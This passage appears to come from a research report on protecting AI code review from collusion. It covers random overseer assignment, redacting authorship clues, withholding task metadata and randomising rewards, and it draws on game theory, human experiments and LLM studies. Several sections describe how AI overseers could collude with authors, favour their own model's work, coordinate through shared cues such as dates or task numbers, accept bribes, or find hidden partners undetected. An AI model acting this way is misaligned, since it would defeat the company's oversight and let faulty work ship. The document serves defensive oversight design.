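The contagion results assume that every player is willing to cooperate. Wolitzky and Sugaya considered pools in which each player has a small, independent chance of being committed to always defecting. They showed that when partners are anonymous, cooperation collapses in any large enough pool, no matter how patient the players are.

The agents don't know exactly how many committed reporters are in the pool. If one ordinary agent starts to report everyone, the pool behaves as it would if it had always contained one more committed reporter, which makes almost no difference in a large pool. The agent therefore escapes punishment for reporting and gets the higher score, and every other agent can work this out too.

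Even if agents can recognise their partners, collusion fails when any two of them meet only rarely. In each round, an agent learns only what its current partner did, and by the time it can sort a large pool into colluders and reporters, the rewards are too distant to matter. But if agents can gossip before each review about who is in good standing, information spreads through the pool fast enough to sustain collusion again.

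This suggests that the company could easily add a few overseers to the pool that it has good reason to believe will always report, such as humans or simple programs that look for known faults, without telling the agents how many there are. However, the theorem gives no minimum pool size for a real system, and it describes players who maximise a score. A model trained in a way that inclines it to go along with other agents may do so regardless of how reporting would affect its score.

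### Fixed and random partners in the laboratory

The theory permits both outcomes, so it matters what players actually do. *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh. Two players who cooperated earned 20 cents each, two who defected earned 10 cents each, and a lone defector earned 30 cents while the partner got nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9. For a fixed pair, these payoffs again give a threshold of 1/2. Duffy and Ochs also checked that contagion could sustain full cooperation at that continuation probability in randomly paired groups of up to 30.

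In four sessions of 14 students, the pairs stayed together for a whole game. In another four sessions, the computer formed new pairs every round.

| Share of choices that were cooperative | Fixed pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the first game | 48.2% | 42.9% |
| First half of the session | 46.2% | 10.5% |
| Second half of the session | 63.4% | 4.5% |
| All rounds | 54.9% | 7.5% |

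Both groups started out about equally cooperative, but the pairing rule then made their cooperation levels diverge. When Duffy and Ochs switched a group from fixed to random pairs in the middle of a session, cooperation dropped at once, and it recovered when they switched in the other direction. Random groups of six cooperated no more than random groups of 14, even though defection would have spread back to the player who started it sooner in the smaller groups.

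Most of the students in random pairs were willing to cooperate in principle but couldn't get a norm started among strangers. In a further version of the experiment, Duffy and Ochs first asked each student how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would too. Between half and nearly four fifths of each group named a number, and the rest said they would never cooperate.

Information about a partner's past affected cooperation less than the eBay example might suggest. Some groups learned what their current partner had done in the previous round, and others learned the average payoff in the partner's last match. Cooperation stayed below 20% on average in both cases. One round of history is much less information than a rating built up over years, so this is weak evidence that an approval table would be harmless.

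It is hard to judge how far the result carries over to AI agents. Students who have never met must each discover a strategy like contagion alone, by trial and error, but instances of one model might all arrive at it, or at some other arrangement, because they reason alike.

### Rotation against bribery

Bribery is closer to oversight than the prisoner's dilemma is, because an author wants something from an overseer, whereas the prisoner's dilemma treats both players alike. In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts exposed to corruption, and *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea in an experiment at the University of Bonn.

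Nine students played firms and nine played public officials in each session, for 30 rounds. In each round a firm could offer its official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency, for a fee of 2 talers. An official who accepted got three times the amount, with a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers each, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other participants.

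The corrupt decision therefore cost the official 6 talers, whether or not the firm had paid a bribe. An official who would never see the firm again earned most by keeping the bribe and deciding honestly. In a fixed pair, the official had a reason to make the corrupt decision, because the firm might then offer another bribe in the next round. Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with three new sessions in which the computer matched firms and officials at random every round.

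Rotation cut the average offer from 2.93 talers to 1.65 and the share of corrupt decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who received an offer also returned the favour less often under rotation. Firms in fixed pairs offered 3.43 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, compared with 1.20 more under rotation.

To get more independent data, Abbink matched players only within groups of three firms and three officials, so a firm met the same official again about one round in three. The participants knew that the matching was random but not that the groups were so small. This matters for disclosure, because some of the effect must come from not knowing who the partner was, even though the same pairs met repeatedly.

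Still, about one decision in seven remained corrupt. Experiments with one-off trust games had already found that some people return a favour to a stranger even when it costs them money and brings no later reward. Rotation would not stop an overseer with a similar habit, and the company would have to rely on other overseers to object.

Two later experiments support the main finding but differ on whether rotation also discourages firms from offering bribes. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often with strangers than with regular partners. German firms apparently anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning any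 bribe they took. Rotation didn't change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. Collusion at the code-review company could therefore fall even if attempts to collude don't.

Regulators rotate staff to prevent bribery, but also because officials who deal with the same industry for years can adopt its way of thinking without noticing, as Idowu and colleagues point out. An overseer with a long memory of one author's work might similarly come to treat that author's habits as normal. Random assignment would expose the overseer to other authors and the author to other overseers.

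### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best-known field trial of random assignment comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

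The trial ran for two years and covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to 233 of the plants and kept the old arrangement for the rest. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants as compliant. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because their operators could no longer count on a favourable report.

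Random assignment was only one part of the reform, so it should not get credit for all of these results. According to the research organisation 3ie, a central fund also paid the auditors of treated plants a fixed fee, so no plant decided what its auditor earned. Independent agencies checked a random sample of the auditors' reports, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Every treated plant got the whole package, so comparing these plants with the untreated ones does not show how much each part contributed.

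Random assignment may even have been the least important part. An auditor whose income depends on pleasing plants has a reason to go easy on any plant, including one assigned at random. An AI overseer that earns points whenever a change ships has the same incentive to approve the change whether the overseer was assigned at random or picked by the author. Random assignment stops the author from choosing a lenient overseer and makes a private arrangement harder to keep up, but it can't make the overseers in a lenient pool any stricter.

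The Gujarat audits also show that random assignment can be useful without secrecy, since an auditor who measures a plant's chimneys can hardly hide from its managers. In software, the company can easily hide the overseer, and it has more reason to do so because agents interact much more often than a plant and its auditor do.

### Language models looking for a partner

An agent that approaches a partner without knowing its disposition risks being reported. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) studied how language models deal with this risk. They placed three, five or seven agents in a shared channel to work on an ordinary software project. They gave two of the agents a hidden role and told each of the two that any number of the others, including none, might share it. They told the ordinary agents to do their work and flag anything suspicious.

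For up to 15 rounds, every agent posted in the channel, which all of them could read. Each of the two could privately name a suspected partner once, and the pair succeeded if they named each other. Blind guessing would succeed in 25% of trials with three agents, 6.3% with five and 2.8% with seven.

Without guidance on how to proceed, pairs running on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 70%, 43% and 37% of trials, well above chance at every group size. Pairs running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.1 never succeeded. Their private notes suggest that Claude often held back because of the risk of detection, while GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other agent to reveal itself. When Kaushik and colleagues added general guidance, all three models did better, though GPT-5.1 still succeeded in only 3% of trials in groups of seven. So at least some models failed more because of what they chose to try than because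 they lacked the ability.

The researchers assigned the hidden role, so the experiment tested whether the models could find a partner and does not show that any of them would look for one unprompted. None of the three models is among the strongest today, and each cell of the experiment had only 30 trials. Even so, the results weigh against a design that relies on uncertainty about partners alone, because two agents with a common aim can sometimes find each other among strangers, and the ordinary agents never flagged them.

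The agents also had advantages that a company can remove. They had up to 15 rounds in one channel with the same colleagues, and each could see how the others responded to its posts. An overseer drawn after submission sees one locked change, returns one verdict, and probably never deals with that author again. With no second round, neither can confirm a guess about the other. For the one model that managed without advice, success also fell from 70% in groups of three to 37% in groups of seven. This suggests that a larger pool makes the search harder, though 37% is still thirteen times the rate of blind guessing in a group of seven.

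## Removing signs of who wrote the work

Random assignment keeps an author from choosing its overseer, but the overseer may still work out who the author is and go easy on it for that reason. Academic journals and conferences have the same problem with human reviewers. Many use *double-blind review*, which hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other. A reviewer can still guess who wrote a paper from its topic, from the authors' citations of earlier papers, or from a draft posted online.

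An AI overseer has fewer clues of that kind, but it may have a better one if it runs on the same model as the author, because the change will look much like what the overseer would have written. Deleting the author's name is therefore not enough to hide who wrote the change.

### What gives an author away

*Redaction* means removing or rewriting parts of an input before the overseer sees it. The company can redact at several levels, from a database field to the substance of the work.

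| Sign of authorship | Example in a code change | How to redact it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A field that names the agent or its model | Delete the field |
| Name in the text | A comment the agent signed, or a folder named after it | Search for known names and put neutral ones in their place |
| Formatting | Headings and bullet points in the description, spacing in the code | Run every change through one automatic formatter |
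| Word choice | Favourite phrases and variable names | Swap some words for synonyms, or have a model rewrite the text |
| Opinions and decisions | Which of several possible fixes the author chose | No redaction works without changing the work itself |

The company can still ship the author's original. A program can keep that version, send the overseer a redacted copy, and match the overseer's objections to the original lines afterwards.

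Deleting a label is easy and safe. Rewriting the work is riskier, because the model doing the rewriting might fix a bug that the overseer is supposed to catch, or add a new one. The company can run the same tests on the original and the rewrite and discard any rewrite that behaves differently, though tests won't catch every difference.

### How well style identifies a model

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a text reveals about the model that wrote it. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% expected from guessing. To find out where the clues were, they altered the answers in various ways and trained a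 new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier read | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

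A model can usually be identified from its vocabulary alone or its formatting alone, so an automatic formatter is worth having but won't hide much by itself. Asking models to write differently doesn't help much either. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to answer in plain text, the accuracy of identifying which model wrote an answer fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Summarising the work removes the most signs of who wrote it, but an overseer can't find a bug in code by reading a summary of it.

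Style identifies a model much better than it identifies a particular instance. Sun and colleagues also tried to tell apart answers that one model had produced under different sampling settings, which control how random its word choice is. Their classifier was right less than 60% of the time when choosing between two settings, where guessing would give 50%. In a pool of clones, an overseer trying to return a favour to a particular colleague would therefore struggle to recognise it by style, unless the colleague's memory had given it distinctive habits. An overseer that is lenient towards every copy of its own model doesn't need to tell the copies apart.

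Newer results look more encouraging for redaction, but less so given what the classifier had trained on. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, had seven models write about financial risk and then had other models rewrite the passages. A classifier identified the source of the originals 98.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and to 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Guessing would give about 14%. Translating the passages into another language and back lowered accuracy only to 96.7%.

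That classifier had trained only on original passages. When Armstrong trained another kind of classifier on rewritten examples as well, it identified the source more than 99% of the time. Even when the training left out one of the four kinds of rewriting, accuracy on that kind averaged 95.7%. Rewriting apparently hides the clues that a reader already knows but leaves others that a reader can learn from examples labeled with their source. The company should therefore avoid giving its overseers such examples, whether by revealing the author after the verdict or by training overseers on redacted changes that carry the author's name.

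The choice of rewriting model also matters. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that paraphrased text takes on the style of the model that paraphrased it. If one outside model rewrites every change, all the changes will drift towards that model's style. If the overseer's own model does the rewriting, other authors' work will start to resemble the overseer's.

### Whether the overseer notices

Text can contain clues to its author that the overseer doesn't use. *Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell its own output from that of others, and models are often poor at it when asked directly. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to identify which of ten models had written a text, and they scored close to chance. When they only had to say whether they had written the text themselves, most scored below 90%, the accuracy a model would get by always answering no.

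Earlier studies disagree about whether models can recognize their own outputs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three of them. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to distinguish their own outputs, and that this ability was associated with a preference for them. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition, because the models picked whichever answer they thought best. Laine and colleagues got mixed results, with some models clearly above chance.

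A model may also respond differently to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured models' *entropy*, their uncertainty about what comes next as they read. All five models in one comparison were less uncertain when reading their own text than when reading any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights, and it grew with size. At about 70 billion weights, the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats, a unit of entropy. A drop of 0.4 nats is equivalent to having a third fewer equally likely continuations to choose from. Today's leading models are probably much larger, so a model's failure to identify its own text when asked is only weak evidence that it doesn't respond to that text differently.

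### Replacing two words, and rewriting everything

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. It does the most damage when the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival answer is right. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether redaction reduces self-preference in those cases.

Mahbub and Feng used five models as judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 4,200 words and multiple-choice questions whose correct answers are known. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason for it. A judge then read the passage, the question and two answers, one of them its own, and picked the better one. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs with exactly one correct answer. They also ran each comparison twice, swapping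 the order of the answers, and discarded it if the two verdicts differed.

The three larger judges were more accurate overall, but their accuracy dropped sharply when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner in 73% of its contests with other models, but it had won 66%. When its own answer was wrong, it was less accurate than both Llama-4 judges, even though it was more accurate than Llama-4-Scout overall.

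In a separate conversation, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, self-recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63. If recognition causes the preference, disguising the judge's answer should reduce both.

To disguise the judge's answer, another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced only two words with synonyms, avoiding common function words and words from the question. The judges then recognized their own answers less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. Mahbub and Feng then repeated the test with four more judges.

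| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong: before | After | Self-recognition: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The improvement is consistent but small, and three of these four judges still got about two thirds of the cases wrong. The link to recognition is also weaker than the correlation suggests. Mistral-Small improved the most, although it had hardly recognised its own answers. Perhaps it had favoured those answers because they were familiar, without identifying them as its own, and the synonyms made them less familiar.

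Clumsy synonyms could have produced the same result by making the judge's answer worse. Mahbub and Feng tested this by paying 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the change, and the raters saw no difference in quality. Mahbub and Feng also showed the altered answers to judges that hadn't written them, and those judges changed their preferences much less. Redaction can still reduce accuracy when the judge's own answer is right. Across all the pairs, six of the nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8%.

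The same approach worked on code. Mahbub and Feng had two Llama models judge solutions to programming problems after another model restyled the judge's own code, leaving its comments unchanged. They discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output no longer matched the original's on the test cases. When the judge's own solution was wrong, its accuracy rose in eight of the twelve pairings of judge and opponent (six per judge) and stayed the same in the other four. Some of these comparisons seem to rest on very few cases, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

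Mahbub and Feng tested a complete rewrite by having each judge paraphrase the rival answer, so that both answers would read as if the judge had written them. Self-recognition and self-preference both went up, even though changing only two words helps.

They attribute this to *shared belief*. Even when both answers have the same style, the judge can tell them apart by their claims, and it chooses the one it agrees with. Since it chose the wrong option when it answered the question itself, it tends to choose that option again as judge. On this view, redaction can't remove self-preference completely, because judging requires the judge to use its beliefs about what is correct.

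To test whether style still mattered, they set it against belief by pairing the rival's option with an explanation the judge had written, and the judge's option with one the rival had written. The three stronger judges became more inclined to pick the rival's correct option when it came with their own explanation. Style can therefore pull a capable judge away from its earlier opinion, which suggests that both style and belief influence its choice.

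The shared-belief reading makes sense, but the paraphrasing test doesn't settle it. The judge rewrote only the rival's answer, and a poor paraphrase could have weakened a correct argument. The recognition question also became odd because the judge had now worded both answers and could tell them apart by little except their content. A fairer test for the code-review company would have an outside model rewrite both answers, which Mahbub and Feng didn't try.

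### How much of the favouritism is real

A judge that answered a question wrongly may also be bad at judging answers to it. It might then vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, and when that answer is its own, the vote looks like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction for this.

1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and a rival got right.
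2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the rival's.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a different model, keep the rival's answer, and measure again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The remainder is the extra support a wrong answer gets because the judge wrote it. The correction covered three of Mahbub and Feng's five judges on the QuALITY questions. In the table, the middle column is the difference between the other two.

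| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 points |

Two of the judges were harder on their own mistakes than on other models'. Only Llama-4-Scout still favored itself, and most of its apparent bias disappeared too.

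Roytburg and colleagues applied the same correction to four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, the judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one.

This conflicts with Mahbub and Feng less than it seems to. They also found harmful self-preference only in their three larger judges, and the two judges that lost their bias under the correction were the small ones. The correction didn't cover DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-4-Maverick. In other tests, some large models kept a considerable bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it voted for comparable wrong answers from other models.

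The correction makes the correlation of 0.63 harder to interpret. A judge that can't identify its own answer may pick the one it agrees with, as the models in Davidson and colleagues' study apparently did. It would then give the same reply to "which is yours?" and "which is correct?", so the two would correlate without any recognition. The synonym test is better evidence that style matters, because replacing two words shouldn't change which answer the judge agrees with.

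The correction means that much of what looks like favouritism at the company may be an overseer failing to see the bug, and redaction can't fix that failure.

### What deleting the label achieves

The judges in those studies are well behind today's best models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them.

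The main measure of bias is how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other seven judges do on average. If the others rank an answer 4.5 on average and the judge that wrote it ranks it 2, the bias is 2.5 places. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible 7. The bias was only 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

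Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the model's name shown on every answer. The judges' bias toward their own work fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. If hiding the names made any practical difference here, it slightly increased the bias.

These figures don't show how much of the bias comes from style. A judge might rank its own answer highly because it holds the same medical opinions as when it wrote the answer, and comparing it with other judges doesn't rule that out. Physicians hadn't finished their review of the answers, so it is also unclear which judges were more accurate.

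Labels had a much larger effect in an experiment that removed style altogether. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, gave ten models 200 one-sentence story elements and asked them to choose 20 that would work well together. The models wrote nothing, so only their choices could identify them. A simple classifier identified the right model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

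The same ten models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. They then labeled the selections "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled as the judge's own. All ten judges showed this pattern, and the true author made no difference.

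The effect also appeared with research proposals that an outside model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score.

It isn't obvious why labels mattered so much in Chae and colleagues' study and so little in Ansari and colleagues'. One possibility is that the medical judges saw a model's name, which a model may not connect with itself, while the story judges were told outright that the work was their own. The medical answers also kept their style, so a label had less to add. In either case, the company should delete labels, since doing so has no downside and can prevent a real bias. It should especially avoid phrases such as "review your previous answer" in an overseer's instructions.

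The story experiment also limits how far shared belief can explain self-preference. The models' choices reflected their tastes, but the judges didn't favour their own choices when those choices were unlabelled. Shared belief may matter mostly when a question has a right answer that the judge can work out again, as in reading comprehension and code review.

### From favouritism to collusion

None of these experiments gave the judges a reason to collude. They were told to pick the better answer and had nothing to gain by choosing their own. When redaction made them fairer, it weakened a habit of favouring their own answers. An overseer deliberately looking for a partner might behave differently, because it could search for any clues left after redaction and act on a weak one. The model being overseen might also want the overseer to recognise it, whereas the models being judged in these experiments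 simply answered the question. Rewriting can also disrupt hidden messages, but a test of self-preference doesn't measure that.

Armstrong's figures give a rough idea of what redaction could achieve when an overseer deliberately favours its own model. Suppose the overseer passes every faulty change it attributes to its own model and reports all the others. If it recognises its own model's work 98.7% of the time, nearly all of that model's faulty changes get through. If rewriting cuts recognition to 29%, about 29% get through, plus some changes from other authors that the overseer mistakes for its own model's. Drawing several overseers wouldn't lower that figure much if they were clones, because clones reading the same text would probably make the same guess. Giving each a differently rewritten copy might help, though nobody in these studies tried it.

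Redaction also doesn't stop an overseer that cooperates with every author, because such an overseer doesn't need to recognise anyone. Hiding names could even make the problem harder for engineers to notice if they keep no record of who wrote what.

A direct test would reward overseers for passing faulty work by their own model, then compare how often they passed it with author labels, without labels, and after a full rewrite. If the rewrite lowered that rate to the rate for other models' work, it would have kept overseers from recognizing their own model's work even when they had a reason to try. The hidden-role experiment by Kaushik and colleagues comes closest to this test because its agents had a reason to find each other, but it didn't test whether disguising their style would have stopped them.

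## Withholding facts about the task

A redacted change can still reach the overseer with plenty of information about the review. In most software companies, the tracking system attaches *task metadata*, or facts about a task other than its content, such as a date, a task number, a priority and a list of reviewers. The company has two reasons to withhold them. Two agents that see the same fact can both base their behaviour on it, and an author that knows what its overseer stands to gain or lose can work out what the overseer would give up by doing it a favour.

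Withholding a fact is cheap only if the check doesn't need it.

| Fact | Does the check need it? | What the company can provide instead |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Seldom, though an overseer may need to know whether a certificate has expired | The answer to that question, from a program that can read the clock |
| Task number | No, only the software that returns the verdict does | A new random number for each reader |
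| Stakes | Sometimes, since a change to the payment system deserves more care than a spelling fix | The same strict instructions for every change |
| Position in a sequence | Only if the change builds on earlier ones | The earlier code, without numbers or dates |
| Other reviewers | No | Nothing |
| Audit status | No | A general notice that engineers recheck some reviews |

The company can act on the stakes of a change without disclosing them to the overseers. A program can send a payment change to five overseers and a spelling fix to one, while showing each overseer only the change and the usual instructions. The company can also withhold which reviews will be audited. Every overseer may know that engineers recheck one review in twenty, but if an overseer can tell which one, it has a reason to be careful only on that review.

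The same questions arise for what a model learns in training. *Reframing Superintelligence*, as adapted in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, suggests training systems on different information if they solve different problems. Each system would receive only the information its task requires, which often excludes the general circumstances.

### How a shared cue replaces a message

In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann described how players can coordinate through signals they observe, without communicating. The players' signals may be related, and each player has a rule that assigns an action to every signal they could get. The rules form a *correlated equilibrium* if no player, having seen their own signal, can expect to do better by breaking their rule while the others follow theirs.

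Traffic lights are the standard example. Two drivers reach a crossroads at the same time, and each can go or stop. The first number in each cell is driver A's score and the second is driver B's.

| | B goes | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −9, −9 | 1, 0 |
| A stops | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B goes with probability *q*, going earns A an average of 1 − 10*q*, while stopping earns 0. Without a light or any other way to tell the drivers apart, the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is for each to go with probability 1/10. They then crash 1% of the time, both stop 81% of the time, and earn 0 on average.

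Now a light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances. The driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so going earns 1 instead of 0. The driver who sees red knows that the other will go, so going would lose 9. Neither gains by disobeying, so they never crash and each scores 0.5 on average, even though they haven't communicated and nothing forces them to obey the light.

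In code review, a date or a task number can serve as a shared cue. For example, an author might cut corners on one change in ten, and an overseer might let faults through on one change in ten. If they choose those changes independently, their choices overlap on one change in a hundred, and the overseer reports nine tenths of the author's bad work. The overseer reports none of it if both use the same cue to choose.

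### Removing a cue or breaking the link

The company only has to hide a cue from one of the two parties. If the author needs the date to do its work, the company can withhold it from just the overseer.

When the author and the overseer both need the same kind of fact, each can get a different version. For example, the author can see a change numbered 4471 while the overseer sees it numbered 9038, and a program that neither can read matches the two. The numbers must be unrelated. If the company converts one into the other by a fixed rule, they still change together, and each agent can still condition its behavior on its own number.

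Blurring a cue may not be enough either, because signals can help two parties coordinate even when they don't always match. In the crossroads game, a driver who sees green should go as long as the other driver goes at most one time in ten. So the lights would still coordinate the drivers even if both occasionally showed green. Likewise, rounding every date to the nearest month leaves the author and overseer with a fact they nearly always share.

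Shuffling the tasks prevents two reviewers from matching their choices by a task's position in the sequence. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, prove a version of this for schemes that pay two reviewers according to how their reports match. Both reviewers get the same tasks, the second in a random order. A reviewer that behaves differently from task to task then earns, on average, exactly what it would earn by using the average of those behaviours on every task, because any position in the first list is equally likely to line up with any position in the second. In the earlier illustration, a pair that relies on position would again coincide on one change in a hundred.

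The proof assumes that nothing distinguishes the tasks except what each reviewer observes when it examines them. Code changes don't meet that assumption, because the author and overseer both have to read the change and can use its length, its file names or a number in the request as a cue. Some of these cues are really metadata, such as a date in a log message, and the company can redact them. But it can't redact everything they both read, because that would leave nothing to review.

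Hiding metadata still has some value, because it removes the cues that are easiest to use. Two agents that rely on the content instead need a shared rule for which feature counts. They must have learned that rule in training or agreed on it earlier, unless both pick the same feature because it stands out (a *focal point*).

### Making a side deal hard to price

Some facts make bribery easier even if only the author knows them. An author that wants to bribe the overseer for a favourable report has to offer at least as much as the overseer would lose by being dishonest. If the author knows that amount, it can offer slightly more and be sure the bribe will work. The company can therefore make bribery less reliable by keeping the overseer's reward secret and varying it at random.

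The following illustration uses invented numbers. A favourable report is worth 0.8 to the author, and the overseer earns a reward for honesty, which it loses if it takes a bribe. The author makes one offer, which the overseer accepts or refuses.

- If the author knows that the reward is 0.5, it offers just above 0.5. The overseer always accepts, and the author keeps almost 0.3.
- If the reward is private and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, an offer of *b* succeeds with probability b. The author's expected gain is b × (0.8 − b), which is highest at b = 0.4. That offer succeeds 40% of the time and earns the author 0.16 on average.

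Secrecy stops 60% of the deals without raising the average reward, which is 0.5 in both cases. But the result depends on how much the author stands to gain.

| Value of a favourable report to the author | Deals that succeed with a known reward of 0.5 | Deals that succeed with a private reward between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% |

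In the first row, the fixed reward was already high enough to prevent any deal, and randomising it lets a small bribe win over some overseers. Secrecy stops helping once a favourable report is worth at least twice the highest possible reward, as in the last row, because the author then gains most by offering enough to win over every overseer.

This only works if the overseer knows its own reward. If neither party knows it, an overseer that cares only about its average score accepts any offer above 0.5, and the author again knows what offer will succeed. Hiding the reward from both parties is no better than announcing the average. In audits, telling each overseer privately how closely engineers are watching it makes it harder for the author to guess what offer the overseer will accept, but some overseers then learn that nobody is watching.

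### Random rewards for inspectors

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) analyses this idea for inspectors who investigate crime. An agent decides whether to break the rules, for example by dumping waste. A monitor always sees what the agent did, but can destroy the evidence in return for a bribe. The authorities detect a false report with some probability, and the monitor then loses their pay. The authorities choose the possible amounts of the monitor's pay and the probability of each. The agent knows these, but only the monitor knows the actual amount.

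In a version with simple numbers, breaking the rules earns the agent 10, a truthful report costs the agent 20, and the authorities detect half of all false reports. A monitor paid 20 loses 10 on average by lying, so the agent would have to pay a bribe of 10, its whole profit. If every monitor earns the same, the authorities must pay each one 20 to deter the agent.

They can achieve the same by paying half of the monitors 20 and the other half nothing. A tiny bribe now works on the unpaid half, but the others report the agent. The agent gains 10 every time and loses 20 half the time, so it only breaks even on average. A bribe of 10 works on everyone but again uses up the profit. Neither bribe makes breaking the rules profitable, and the average cost has dropped from 20 to 10. The cheapest scheme that Ortner and Chassang derive also pays half of the monitors nothing, but pays the others varying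 amounts between 0 and 20. By their formula, it costs about 6.1 on average.

These savings come from deterring the agent, since half the monitors will take almost any bribe. If an AI author cuts corners regardless of the odds, half the overseers in such a scheme offer no protection.

The savings also assume that all monitors are equally willing to lie. But monitors may differ in how much they dislike lying, and the agent may already be unsure how reluctant its monitor is. Ortner and Chassang show that random pay still helps if low levels of reluctance are more common than high ones throughout the relevant range. If high levels are more common, fixed pay works better, because random pay mostly gives the agent more chances to find a monitor it can bribe cheaply.

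A company that doesn't know which case applies can look for evidence in its own review records. The total number of reports is a poor guide, since it can rise because overseers have become more honest or because authors have become worse. Ortner and Chassang instead compare monitors with different incentives under one existing policy. For example, overseers with rewards of 5, 10 and 15 might report faults in 2%, 5% and 12% of their reviews. If the company replaces some of the overseers who get 10 with equal numbers who get 5 and 15, the average reward stays the same. But the new overseers would report faults in 7% of reviews on average, compared with 5% for those they replace, so replacing a few overseers this way should make cutting corners less profitable. The company has to proceed gradually, because authors will adjust their offers. It also has to assign reviews randomly, so that overseers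 at each reward level see comparable work.

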